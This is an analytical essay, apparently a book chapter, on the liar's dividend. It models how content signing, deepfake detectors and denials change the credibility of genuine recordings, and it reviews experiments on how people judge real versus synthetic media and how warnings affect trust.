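Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If no recordings are signed, 665 genuine ones and 30 fakes pass, so a recording that passes is 96 per cent likely to be genuine. If 90 per cent of the genuine recordings are signed, only 70 are left unsigned, and about 66 of those pass, alongside the same 30 fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is then only 69 per cent likely to be genuine, though the fakes and the detector have not changed.

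Most people watch recordings without a detector. Before her warning, the viewer in the earlier example of response bias judged 80 per cent of genuine items and 60 per cent of fakes to be real. If she relies only on her own judgement, these figures replace 1−f and 1−s respectively.

| Share of genuine recordings signed | Looks real to the viewer | Passes a detector that catches 70% of fakes | Passes a detector that catches 90% of fakes |
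|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| Half | 61% | 79% | 92% |
| 90% | 24% | 42% | 69% |

*Chance that an unsigned recording is genuine when 30 per cent of all recordings are synthetic. Both detectors wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine recordings.*

Darapaneni and colleagues define the liar's dividend as one minus this chance, so it would be 31 per cent in the bottom right-hand corner. This differs from Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend because it measures how much a rational viewer would doubt a genuine recording before anyone has denied it.

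The formula also leaves out the genuine recordings that the detector flags by mistake. With no signing, the better detector flags 270 fakes and 35 genuine recordings, so a viewer who knows nothing else about a flagged recording should give it only an 11 per cent chance of being genuine. Anyone who knew only the detector's score for the café video of Netanyahu was in this position. Darapaneni and colleagues expect such mistakes to fall mainly on compressed, badly lit phone footage, which is the kind people film at rallies.

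### Why signing hurts unsigned recordings

The formula is easier to follow as odds, because each piece of evidence then has its own factor:

odds that it is genuine = (1−π)/π × (1−k) × (1−f)/(1−s)

The middle factor is the effect of the missing signature. If nobody signs, it equals 1 and the viewer learns nothing. If 90 per cent of genuine recordings are signed, it equals 0.1, so a missing signature cuts the odds to a tenth of what they were. Darapaneni and colleagues think provenance is supposed to work this way, because the penalty gives anyone who wants to be believed a reason to sign. They expect that eventually "the only unsigned recordings are the ones nobody vouches for".

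If viewers fully believe signed recordings, average belief in the genuine recordings that look real to the unaided viewer rises from 76 to 92 per cent. With the better detector, it rises only from 96 to 97 per cent. But belief in the tenth of genuine recordings that are unsigned falls to 24 per cent in the first case and 69 per cent in the second.

Political campaigns can easily avoid being in that tenth, but a bystander with an old phone can't, nor can someone whose messaging app strips the record out, as WhatsApp does by default. Just Security's *Truth, Trust and AI* reports on the human rights organisation WITNESS's consultations with grassroots groups in Latin America, Africa, the United States and South-East Asia. It warns that people documenting abuses may have to prove painstakingly that every clip is real, while those they accuse can simply claim it is fake. A viewer who discounted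 all unsigned footage at the same rate would add to that burden.

But a rational viewer wouldn't use the same k for every clip. If a clip reached her through an app that strips out provenance records, the missing signature means nothing, because genuine clips from that app are unsigned too. If it supposedly came from a broadcaster that signs all its footage, the missing signature is a strong reason for doubt. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says that missing credentials "leave origin unresolved", which is right where signing is rare or the viewer doesn't know how common it is. The review also notes that a valid signature cannot establish that the scene itself is true, so signed recordings don't deserve complete belief either.

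Forgers may make fewer unsigned fakes once such fakes stop persuading people, and unsigned recordings would then regain some credibility. But for their credibility to return from 69 to 96 per cent, the synthetic share would have to fall from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent.

### A second recording

Suppose that a second unsigned clip of the same event appears, filmed from another angle, and also passes the better detector. The first clip left the viewer at 69 per cent, or odds of about 2.2 to 1. If the event happened, say there was a 1 in 5 chance that a second clip would surface. If it didn't, there was a 1 in 50 chance that someone would fake a matching one. The second clip's likelihood ratio is then

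(0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.1) = 9.5

where the top is the chance that a genuine second clip surfaces, is unsigned and passes, and the bottom is the chance that a matching fake surfaces and passes. The odds rise to about 21 to 1, or 95 per cent. One more clip has almost made up for the missing signature.

This works only if the two clips are independent. If the same software made both fakes, a detector that missed the first will probably miss the second. In the extreme case, it is certain to miss the second, so the denominator rises from 0.1 to 1, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95, and the second clip adds no support. The second clip would also be much weaker evidence if a forger could produce a matching clip from another angle as easily as the first, which nobody could do in the Lewandowski case.

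*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) cites a similar requirement in Scots criminal law, under which one witness's testimony cannot prove a crucial fact without evidence from a second independent source. By the same reasoning, a second detector trained on the same fakes as the first is poor corroboration. A hospital record, or testimony from a witness who has never seen the clip, could be very good corroboration because neither comes from a video generator.

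### What a denial is worth

When the person in the recording calls it fake, that is one more piece of evidence, and it has a likelihood ratio of its own:

P(denial | genuine) / P(denial | fake)

A denial should lower a viewer's belief that a recording is genuine only if innocent people, who are shown in fakes, deny more often than guilty people, who are shown in genuine recordings. If both groups always deny, the ratio of the guilty denial rate to the innocent one is 1, and the viewer should ignore the denial. If the innocent always deny and the guilty do so half the time, the ratio is 0.5. A denial then lowers the probability that the recording is genuine from 96 per cent to 92, or from 69 per cent to 53, so it lowers it much more when the evidence was already weak. If nine in ten of the guilty deny, a denial makes little difference in either case.

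So if lying has no consequences for the liar, his denial does not make a rational viewer more doubtful of a genuine recording. He benefits only from the viewer's existing doubt, and would benefit just as much from staying silent, unless the viewer took silence as a confession. Punishing people whose denials turn out to be false would deter some guilty people from denying, but it would also make the remaining false denials more persuasive.

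Denying a recording might still help for several reasons. An innocent person can often add something checkable, such as a train ticket for the night in question, which a guilty person may find hard to match. A denial may also alert a viewer who has never thought about deepfakes to the possibility of one. And it can be useful without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) points out that in an international criminal trial, a claim of fakery may delay proceedings or force expensive disputes between experts even if the judges eventually reject it.

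### Which fakes to count

Everything so far depends on π, and nobody can look up the right value for a particular clip. Only relevant and convincing fakes should count, so neither the synthetic share of all online video nor that of all political video is the right figure for Tom's clip of the police. When Harris wrote *Real Fakes*, most deepfakes were pornographic, and he saw little reason for them to weaken a video of a politician's speech. He compares this to a used-car lot, where frequent lies about cars are no reason to doubt what people say about unrelated matters. But Harris admits that he has no rule for deciding which fakes are relevant. They might be fakes that show the same person, show the same kind of act, or come from the same website.

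Even a perfect count of fakes might not be enough. Harris imagines a genuine video of a politician using a slur, which surfaces just before an election. No relevant deepfake exists, but only because the politician's opponents dropped their plan to make one when the real video appeared. A viewer could very easily have been fooled, and that seems to matter even though no fake exists. But the ability to make fakes is too broad a test on its own, just as Marta's ability to lie is not enough reason to doubt her. Harris settles on the propensity of fakes to appear, which depends on who has the ability and motive to make or remove them. Fallis's ratio already fits this view, because P(video | no event) is a probability and needn't match the number of fakes that exist.

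Motive makes a large difference to π. Software can fake a politician uttering a platitude as easily as one uttering a slur, but hardly anyone would bother to fake the platitude, so a viewer should use a higher π for the slur. This makes it harder to hold guilty politicians accountable, because the recordings that viewers should doubt most are also the ones those politicians most want to deny.

The source can matter more than everything else in the formula. If a newspaper that traces whoever filmed a clip publishes 80 per cent of the genuine clips it receives and 2 per cent of the fakes, its decision to publish multiplies the odds that a clip is genuine by 40. That factor is four times as large as the one for a missing signature, and it raises the probability that an unsigned clip is genuine from 69 to 99 per cent. A viewer whose π is already the share of fakes among clips from anonymous accounts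 shouldn't discount a clip again because its account is anonymous, since that would count the same fact twice.

The model is therefore more useful for showing what raises or lowers credibility than for giving a figure for any one clip. The 30 per cent is an assumption, not an estimate of how much political video is synthetic. If only 3 per cent of relevant clips were synthetic, an unsigned recording that passed the better detector would still be 97 per cent credible, even if nine in ten genuine recordings were signed.

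### Whether viewers reason this way

Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that most voters don't update their beliefs as the model requires. They cite research in which fake news stories had little persuasive effect and reached mainly people who already agreed with them. They think the main harm is that people feel entitled to disbelieve genuine material.

Even a perfectly rational viewer has to rely on what she believes the share of fakes to be, not the actual share. If she thinks that half of all clips are fake when the true figure is one in twenty, she will start out 50 per cent sure that an unsigned clip is genuine, when she should be 95 per cent sure. News coverage of deepfakes could therefore reduce belief in genuine recordings even if no new fakes appeared. Consistent with this, Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* suggests that false claims of fakery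 may become more effective as awareness of deepfakes rises. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues, in which denials worked against written reports but largely failed against video, are also consistent with this reasoning if voters found the written reports less convincing to begin with.

Barari, Lucas and Munger found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. This may be bias, but it could also come from different prior estimates. Suppose a video shows a politician taking a bribe. Before watching it, a supporter puts the odds that the bribe happened at 1 to 999, and an opponent puts them at 1 to 9. If both apply a likelihood ratio of 100 to the video, the supporter ends up 9 per cent sure and the opponent 92 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly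 from their prior estimates, though at least one of them may have started with a foolish one. To detect bias in how people weigh the video itself, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think the bribe is before showing them the video.

Some beliefs can lead a viewer to trust a politician more after seeing evidence against him. Szeidl and Szucs (2024), in *The Political Economy of Alternative Realities*, model a politician who persuades voters that a hostile elite conspires to criticise him because it dislikes his ideology. Voters who believe him treat the elite's criticism as a point in his favour, and he becomes less accountable. Their model isn't about deepfakes, but a scandal video could have the same effect. If a supporter thinks such a video is three times as likely to appear when a politician is honest and threatens powerful people as when he is corrupt, its likelihood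 ratio for corruption is one third, and she should trust him more after watching it. A second video from the same opponents would strengthen her belief. To change her mind, the evidence would have to come from someone she doesn't think is part of the plot.

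## Experiments that show people synthetic content

The earlier calculations assumed, as an example, that a viewer called 80 per cent of genuine items real. Researchers measure the actual figure with sorting tests, in which people see a mixture of genuine and synthetic items and say which is which. Reports of these tests usually lead with overall accuracy or the share of fakes that people missed, but the share of genuine items that people called fake is more useful for studying distrust.

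### How often people reject genuine items

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, collected 271 real clips, each showing one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 synthetic counterparts. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound and labelled each one real or fake. They recognised 76.0 per cent of the genuine clips but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes. The fakes that were hardest to detect came from LTX 2.3, an open-source model, when it started from the first frame of a real clip. Participants called 25.2 per cent of these fake, compared with 24.0 per cent of the genuine clips, so on average they could not tell the two apart.

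The same sessions included clips from two older collections of deepfakes. Participants caught 74.5 per cent of the fakes in one and 69.8 per cent in the other, but they rejected between 24 and 27 per cent of the genuine clips in each of the three collections. People probably apply one standard to all the clips in a mixed batch. More of the newer fakes met that standard, so better AI led people to believe more fakes without making them reject more real footage.

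Other tests found higher rates of rejection. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants recognised 64 per cent of the real clips as real, but only about 48 per cent of the real nature scenes. They answered "real" slightly more than half the time overall, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that viewers tend to assume a video is synthetic.

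In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 website users classified still portraits as real or AI-generated. They were right 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, and called 44 per cent of the real photographs AI-generated. But Pavão had run each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, so these fakes were harder to identify than a random sample would have been.

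In *Sure Enough to Share?*, 973 American adults correctly identified 63.5 per cent of human-made clips and 61.5 per cent of AI-generated ones. Overconfident participants tended to judge clips human-made rather than AI-generated.

| Test | People | Genuine items called fake | Fakes called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, video | about 118 | 24% | 47% | 0.77 | −0.32 |
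| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 87 | 36% | 43% | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| *Sure Enough to Share?*, video | 973 | 37% | 38% | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Pavão, images | 165 | 44% | 48% | 0.19 | −0.05 |
| Speech game, 2021 | 472 | 27% | 27% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Speech game, 2026 | 1,768 | 36% | 29% | 0.92 | 0.10 |

*A negative c is a lean towards "real". The values of d′ and c follow from each test's overall percentages, except in* Sure Enough to Share?*, which averages the values for individual participants.*

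In most of these tests, people leaned slightly towards answering "real" or hardly leaned either way. They rejected many genuine items because they could not tell them from fakes. Someone who judged each portrait by tossing a coin would reject about half of the real photographs without distrusting photographs.

### The speech game

The last two rows of the table come from a public online game in which players hear one clip of English speech at a time and decide whether it is real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) compared the game's results from 2021 and 2026. Players' accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong call this a skepticism shift and argue that players hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have come to distrust real recordings.

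Signal detection theory gives a different account of the same numbers. Players became worse at telling the two kinds of speech apart, with d′ falling from 1.21 to 0.92 between the two years. If they had still favoured neither answer, they would have got about 68 per cent of both kinds right. By that estimate, about 5 of the 8.6 points lost on genuine speech come from poorer discrimination, and fewer than 4 come from a new bias towards answering "fake". As synthetic speech came to sound more like real speech, players seem to have become more reluctant to accept any clip as genuine. This kept up their success at spotting fakes but also made them reject more genuine speech. Viewers in the DF26 test had instead accepted the better fakes as real.

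Part of the change may come from the game itself. It used 13 speech systems in 2021 and 138 in 2026, and it more often selects systems that have fooled earlier players. The genuine speech also differed, because some of the 2026 clips came from a collection published in 2022. If the newer recordings were noisier or more oddly spoken, players would have rejected more of them without becoming more suspicious. The players also chose to take part, and Müller and Choong could not tell whether anyone had played in both years.

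### Why a test makes people more suspicious

Merely asking people whether a clip is real takes them out of the truth default. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment with 40 viewers. Where they looked depended less on whether a video was AI-generated than on whether they thought it was, and when they knew that AI might be involved, they seemed to search for anomalies. Genuine footage contains anomalies too, such as the light on Netanyahu's palm.

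The mix of items has a further effect. Every test in the table was about half fakes, which is far more than most people meet in most places. Someone who wants to give as many right answers as possible should say "real" whenever that is the likelier answer, given both how the item looks and how common fakes are. In the signal detection model, this puts the best threshold at

c = ln(share of fakes / share of genuine items) / d′

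where ln is the natural logarithm. If half the items are fakes, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is exactly halfway between the two averages. The rarer fakes are, the lower the threshold should be, and it should fall furthest for people with a low d′, because what they see tells them so little. The table applies the formula to a viewer with the d′ of 0.77 from the DF26 test.

| Share of fakes | Best c | Genuine items rejected | Fakes caught |
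|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 35% | 65% |
| One in five | −1.8 | 1.4% | 8% |
| One in twenty | −3.8 | fewer than 1 in 10,000 | fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The same viewer, with equally good reasoning, rejects a third of genuine clips in a test where half the clips are fake and almost none where one in twenty is fake. She also catches almost no fakes in the second setting, because she can't tell them from genuine clips well enough to overcome how rare they are. A high rejection rate in a sorting test is therefore weak evidence of how much genuine footage people reject on their phones.

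Participants seem to assume a balanced mix of real and fake clips. Shykula and colleagues didn't tell theirs how many of the 30 clips in a session were fake, yet in most sessions they called close to 15 real, which was the correct number. Players of the speech game could work out the proportion because the game reveals the right answer after every clip. None of the tests varied the share of fakes, so they can't show how much less suspicious people would be if fakes were rare. Real viewers may well adjust less than the ideal viewer.

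*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 that come closer to ordinary viewing. The researchers showed each American participant a single video, in which a presenter explains how viruses work, and then asked whether anyone had digitally altered it. Among people who saw the untouched recording, between 10 and 14 per cent said yes. That is well below the 24 to 44 per cent of genuine items that people rejected in the sorting tests, but the comparison is loose because participants in the 2023 experiments could also answer "I don't know".

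Only about half of those who saw the untouched recording were willing to say that nobody had altered it. They still trusted its message. In the two experiments that report an average for this group, they rated the message about 6.2 out of 7 on a scale that combined "accurate", "authentic" and "believable". So people can be unsure whether a video has been altered and still trust its content, at least when the content is a lesson on measles and nobody has a reason to dispute it.

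### Does a fake lower belief in what comes next?

Everyone in a sorting test sees fakes, so these tests can't show whether seeing fakes makes people reject genuine items. An experiment that tests this needs to include a control group that sees no fakes, and to have both groups judge genuine items afterwards.

In the best-known early experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, communication researchers at Loughborough University in England, used a deepfake that BuzzFeed had made in 2018 to alert people to the technology. In the video, a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump, and then the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned 2,005 British adults to watch one of three versions: a four-second clip containing the insult, a 26-second clip that also ended before the reveal, or the whole video. They describe the experiment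 in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here these deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*.

Between 15 and 17 per cent of each group believed that Obama had called Trump the name in question. So leaving out the reveal did not deceive more people, but it left more of them unsure, about 36 per cent compared with 27.5 per cent. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, even after accounting for their earlier trust in it.

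The article's headline goes further than this, since nobody asked participants about "all news media". Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, explains that editors at the *Washington Post* changed the headline without consulting the two researchers, and that it "somewhat misrepresents our findings". By making people less certain, the deceptive cuts lowered trust by only an estimated 0.015 of a point on a four-point scale. They had no measurable effect on trust by any other route, so trust was nearly the same across the groups. Vaccari and Chadwick controlled which cut people saw but not how uncertain they felt, and people who are easily unsettled by a video may also lose trust in news for other reasons. The experiment supports the claim that a deepfake can confuse people more often than it fools them, but it is weak evidence that confusion then damages trust.

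In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) added a group that saw no deepfake. Their 951 German participants received either a real or a fake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They gave ratings before and after learning whether they had been deceived. People should think less of a clip once they learn it was fake, so a fall in that clip's rating would mean little. Greber, Weikmann and Nikolaou (2022) had therefore planned, in *On being fooled*, to ask about the format in general as well as the clip.

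After the reveal, the credibility of media fell in all three formats among people who had seen a fake but did not change among those who had seen something real. People's confidence in their ability to tell real from fake fell even among those who had seen an authentic item, perhaps because they had not considered until then that it might be fake.

Credibility fell here because participants learned they had been deceived. Outside a laboratory, most people who fall for a deepfake are never personally corrected, and those who are may not believe the correction. Weikmann and colleagues also asked about a kind of media rather than particular recordings. A person could rate video in general as less credible and still believe the next genuine report on the evening news.

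*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of spillover. One group first watched videos clearly labelled as AI-generated, while a control group watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched more videos made by people. Despite the labels, those who had started with AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements, less social connection and more disruption to their sense of what was real.

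If the result holds up, it is a problem for the idea that disclosure keeps synthetic content harmless. But the experiment had only 100 participants, 50 in each group. Experiments of that size are likely to detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, and they tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. The doubt may also have been sensible, because people who have just watched a series of AI videos at a researcher's request have good reason to suspect that the researcher will show them more. To find out whether the doubt outlasts the session, researchers would have to ask the same people a few days later about videos they came across elsewhere.

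Few experiments on this subject follow up with their participants, but Choi (2026) did so in a second wave of *The Modality-Congruent Carryover Effect*. Participants first saw fake celebrity news in social media posts, some as text and some as video. Those who found it hard to tell whether the news was authentic became less confident that they could recognise the truth. Less confident people then found later, unrelated fake news less credible and were less willing to engage with it. The effect stayed within one medium, so difficulty judging a video affected responses to later videos but not to later texts.

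All of the later items were fake, though, so believing them less was the right response. The result fits two explanations. Participants may have become warier of everything in that medium, which would count as spillover if it extended to genuine news, or better at noticing what was wrong with fakes. Choi would have needed genuine items in the second wave to tell the first (a change in c) from the second (a change in d′). Like Vaccari and Chadwick's argument, Choi's also depends on a state of mind that the experiment measured but did not assign.

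Apart from Choi's second wave, these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes of showing them a few clips. Social media users see synthetic content every day, mostly in passing and without being asked to rate it. Repeated exposure could weaken the effect as people get used to AI videos, or it could make doubt a habit, and a single-session experiment can't distinguish the two. The studies with large samples asked about trust in general, while the only one that tested whether people doubted genuine videos had the smallest sample of those that report one. The claim that exposure lowers belief in genuine material is therefore plausible but weakly supported. The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that people think less of media for at least a short time after learning that a fake has fooled them.

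### Genuine footage that looks wrong

Synthetic media can also make genuine recordings less credible by changing how people interpret their flaws. A blurred face or an out-of-sync voice used to suggest a cheap camera or a bad connection, but now it also suggests AI.

Wegmann and colleagues tested this by degrading the genuine video of their presenter. In their first experiment, with 333 people, they laid a faint moving copy of the picture over the original, which produced a double image. The wording was identical, but the message's average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 out of 7. About 74 per cent of those who saw the double image thought that someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14 per cent of those who saw it untouched. The researchers had indeed altered the video, but the presenter and her words were real.

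The second experiment weakens the case somewhat. Its altered videos had a milder double image, a one-second delay between picture and sound, or a slight echo. Credibility averaged 5.87 with the double image and 5.81 with the delay, neither significantly lower than for the untouched video. Both scores were lower than the 6.22 for the echo version, so viewers seem to have tolerated poor sound more readily than a poor picture.

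In the third experiment, software replaced the presenter's face, voice or both. Only replacing both had a significant effect, lowering credibility by 0.54 of a point, from 6.18 to 5.64. The strong double image had lowered the credibility of a genuine recording by almost as much, 0.4 of a point. The deepfakes were crude by the standards of 2026, with faces only 256 pixels wide, and a current generator might leave no flaw for viewers to notice.

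The synthetic face and voice lowered credibility without making the video harder to follow, contrary to Wegmann and colleagues' hypothesis that flaws matter because they make a video harder to understand. Suspicion of alteration predicted credibility better. In all three experiments, people who thought the video had been altered found it less credible, whether or not it had been. This is only a correlation, and some of them may have disliked the message first and then looked for signs of tampering.

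Participants in these experiments did not watch phone footage, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a bystander's clip. The loss of credibility could be smaller, because viewers expect a phone video taken in a crowd to be shaky and blurred and so have less reason to find those flaws suspicious. It could also be much larger, because somebody accused of violence has a strong motive to point at a smeared hand and call the clip AI, whereas nobody had an interest in denying a lesson about viruses. Good image quality does not prevent such claims either, since accounts dismissed genuine images from Minab because the lighting was too good.

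*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) provides some direct evidence on rough footage. The researchers filmed everyday activities with mobile phones, made deepfakes from the videos, and compared how well 200 people and 95 detectors could tell real clips from fake ones. Even at this quality, people were right about 78 per cent of the time. The detectors were right 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and their mistakes included flagging authentic clips as fake. A viewer who trusts a detector over her own judgement may therefore do worse, and she will have a score to show others, as the people who doubted Netanyahu's café video did.

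## Experiments that warn people about synthetic content

In early 2021, far more people had read about deepfakes than had knowingly watched one. For *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) searched Google News for the word on five popular American news sites and got 11,700 results, 62.5 per cent of which contained words such as "threat" or "danger". Only about 4 per cent of Vaccari and Chadwick's participants had already seen the Obama deepfake. Warnings can therefore reach people who have never seen a fake. Researchers can also test a warning without showing anybody a deepfake, so they don't have to separate the two causes of spillover.

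### A warning above the video

Ternovski and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether warnings about deepfakes make voters disbelieve real political videos. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw an ordinary recording, and half saw a version in which software had replaced the actor's face. Half of each group also saw a warning above the video that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The warning didn't say whether the video below it was fake.

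Participants later rated their agreement that a computer had doctored or faked the video, on a scale from −3 to 3. The warning made them more suspicious of both versions, raising the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the genuine recording. These two effects did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so there is no sign that the warning helped participants tell the versions apart.

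The second experiment used a real politician, because nobody could have known a fictional one's real views. Mitt Romney, then the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, promised in a 2002 debate to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The researchers showed the genuine clip to 1,925 people who knew that he was a Republican and would probably find it surprising. Without a warning, 24 per cent agreed that the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35 per cent when there was a warning.

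The warning also made people less likely to believe a true fact about Romney after seeing good evidence for it. The share who said he had ever supported women's access to abortion was 14.1 percentage points lower among those who saw the warning. This drop matters more than the ratings of the video, because someone can suspect a clip and still accept what it shows.

The warning may have had a larger effect than ordinary news coverage would because it appeared above the video. People tend to assume that such a notice is about the video below it, so some participants may have taken the warning as a hint from the researchers. A newspaper article about deepfakes doesn't give readers that kind of hint about the next clip they see. Ternovski and colleagues didn't test how quickly the effect fades. They point out that people outside the laboratory may hear many warnings, which could make the total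 effect larger than in a survey.

### Warnings given in advance

In November 2023, Tulin and colleagues tested a warning that was separate from the news items people judged. They randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch one of two explainer videos, each about two minutes long, or no video. One video showed how to use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. The other used the same tools to make a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes. Everyone then saw eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether each event had ever occurred. Four items were genuine, and four were false and AI-generated.

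The disinformation video multiplied the odds of a "fake" answer by 1.16, so someone who would otherwise reject half of the items would reject about 54 per cent. The effect was similar for genuine and false news. It was small given that most viewers wrote that the video scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe".

The video about art had an odds ratio of 1.11, which could easily have arisen by chance, but its effect also did not differ significantly from that of the disinformation video. The experiment therefore can't show whether people responded to the warning about misuse or just to seeing what the tools could do.

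Tulin and colleagues also calculated d′ and c for each participant and found no significant group differences in either. Discrimination (d′) was barely better than guessing, at 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video. The average c was 0.07 in the control group and 0.22 in the disinformation group, with positive values indicating a lean towards "fake". The higher value would be consistent with the video making people more suspicious, but the difference could be chance.

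The two analyses disagree partly because the odds ratio is calculated from more than 7,000 answers as if they were independent. Each participant gave eight answers, and a suspicious person may answer "fake" to most of them, so the answers contain less information than the same number of independent answers would. The tests of d′ and c use one score per person, which avoids this problem. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a warning lowers belief in genuine news.

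Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested general warnings about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, tips for evaluating news or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false claims, which a control group also rated. Each kind of post had two versions, one based on existing practice and one that the researchers designed to cause less general suspicion.

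Four of the six versions lowered ratings of true claims by 0.10 to 0.13 points in the United States, and four lowered them by 0.13 to 0.16 points in Poland. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. The redesigned versions did no better than the existing ones. Even news coverage explaining that misinformation is rare made people more sceptical of true claims, though more than a third of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed what distinguished their version. Standard tips for spotting fake news did not significantly increase scepticism in any of the three places.

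A warning can reduce belief in false claims more than in true ones and still leave people worse informed overall. In the United States, fact-checks that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered accuracy ratings by 0.35 of a point for false claims and 0.11 for true ones. If the effects were the same for every claim, the harm would outweigh the benefit for anyone who saw more than about three true claims for each false one, and most people see many more than that.

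The effects also faded quickly. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the American participants again a week later, they found no remaining effect on ratings of true or false claims. General trust in institutions such as journalism and science had hardly changed even at first. A single warning therefore seems to do little lasting damage, but the experiment can't show what happens to people who see a new one every few days.

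*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2025) combined warnings with exposure to deepfakes. In this online experiment, people generally found news from reliable sources more credible, but plausible deepfakes weakened that advantage, especially when the platform labelled the deepfakes. Similarly, in the German experiment, the credibility of media fell after people learned that a fake had fooled them. *Content Matters* (Miotto, Priante and Li, 2024) found that plausibility increases engagement with deepfakes, so those that most damage the credibility of reliable news may also attract the most attention.

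### A newspaper's quiz

All of these experiments measured what people said in a survey. A much larger one, reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), also tracked what people did afterwards. Campante and colleagues worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, and presented fuller results in July 2026 in slides with the same title.

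Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 readers took a quiz the newspaper offered by email or in a pop-up window. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to say which pictures in three pairs were AI-generated. The answer for each pair could be the left picture, the right one, both or neither, so guessing would get 25 per cent right. These readers got 28 per cent right. The control group, which saw pairs of real photographs and had to say which countries they were taken in, got 88 per cent right.

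The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. Readers may have become more concerned both because they learned about AI and because they failed at a task they had expected to manage. Concern rose more among those who found the AI quiz hard than among others, but the researchers did not assign difficulty at random. In the control group, people who found their quiz hard behaved much like everyone else, which is some evidence that frustration alone did not cause the rise in concern.

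Trust in news also fell, by 0.1 standard deviations according to the working paper and 0.05 according to the slides. The two figures probably refer to different measures. The slides' appendix implies drops of between 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations for each of six outlets and platforms, and of about 0.09 for an index that averages them. The index has a smaller standard deviation because averaging evens out some of the differences between readers, so the same drop in points is larger when measured in standard deviations. The effect was tiny in either case. Trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by about 0.02 points, from an average of 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3.

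But over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more visits to the newspaper's site than the control group. This comparison covers the roughly 6,000 participants whom the researchers could match with records of their visits and subscriptions. The increase came almost entirely from people who already read the newspaper heavily, and after five days it was no longer statistically significant.

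The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, the share of readers who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI group. This was a large proportional reduction in cancellations, from roughly 4 per cent of subscribers to 3. In *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, Campante and colleagues (2025) estimate that the reduction would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. They had registered trust, browsing and subscriptions among their main outcomes before the experiment began, rather than choosing them after seeing the results.

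In February 2026 a follow-up survey of a separate sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern about misinformation. The estimate of −0.02 standard deviations was precise enough to rule out an effect close to the original 0.3. Trust did not differ significantly either. The earlier concern may have faded, or readers in both groups may have been about equally worried by then. Because the sample was different, the survey can't show how the original participants' views changed.

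### Trusting a newspaper less and reading it more

Campante and colleagues use a simple model to explain why readers might turn to an outlet they have just come to trust less. Readers want accurate news, so an outlet becomes less attractive as the variance of its errors grows. Synthetic media raise this variance by Δ for an outlet that does nothing about them, but only by αΔ for an outlet that checks its material, where α is the fraction of the added variance that gets past its checks.

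Suppose a newspaper has an error variance of 1 and a social media feed has 4, and synthetic media then raise the feed's variance to 8. If the newspaper keeps out nine tenths of the added error (α = 0.1), its own variance rises to 1.4. A reader then has good reason to trust the newspaper slightly less, but she also has more reason to choose it over the feed, because the gap between them has grown from 3 to 6.6. If the newspaper kept out none of the added error, its variance would rise to 5, the gap would still be 3, and she would have less reason to read either.

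Similarly, people who hear about food poisoning in their city might trust every restaurant a little less but eat more often at the one whose kitchen they know.

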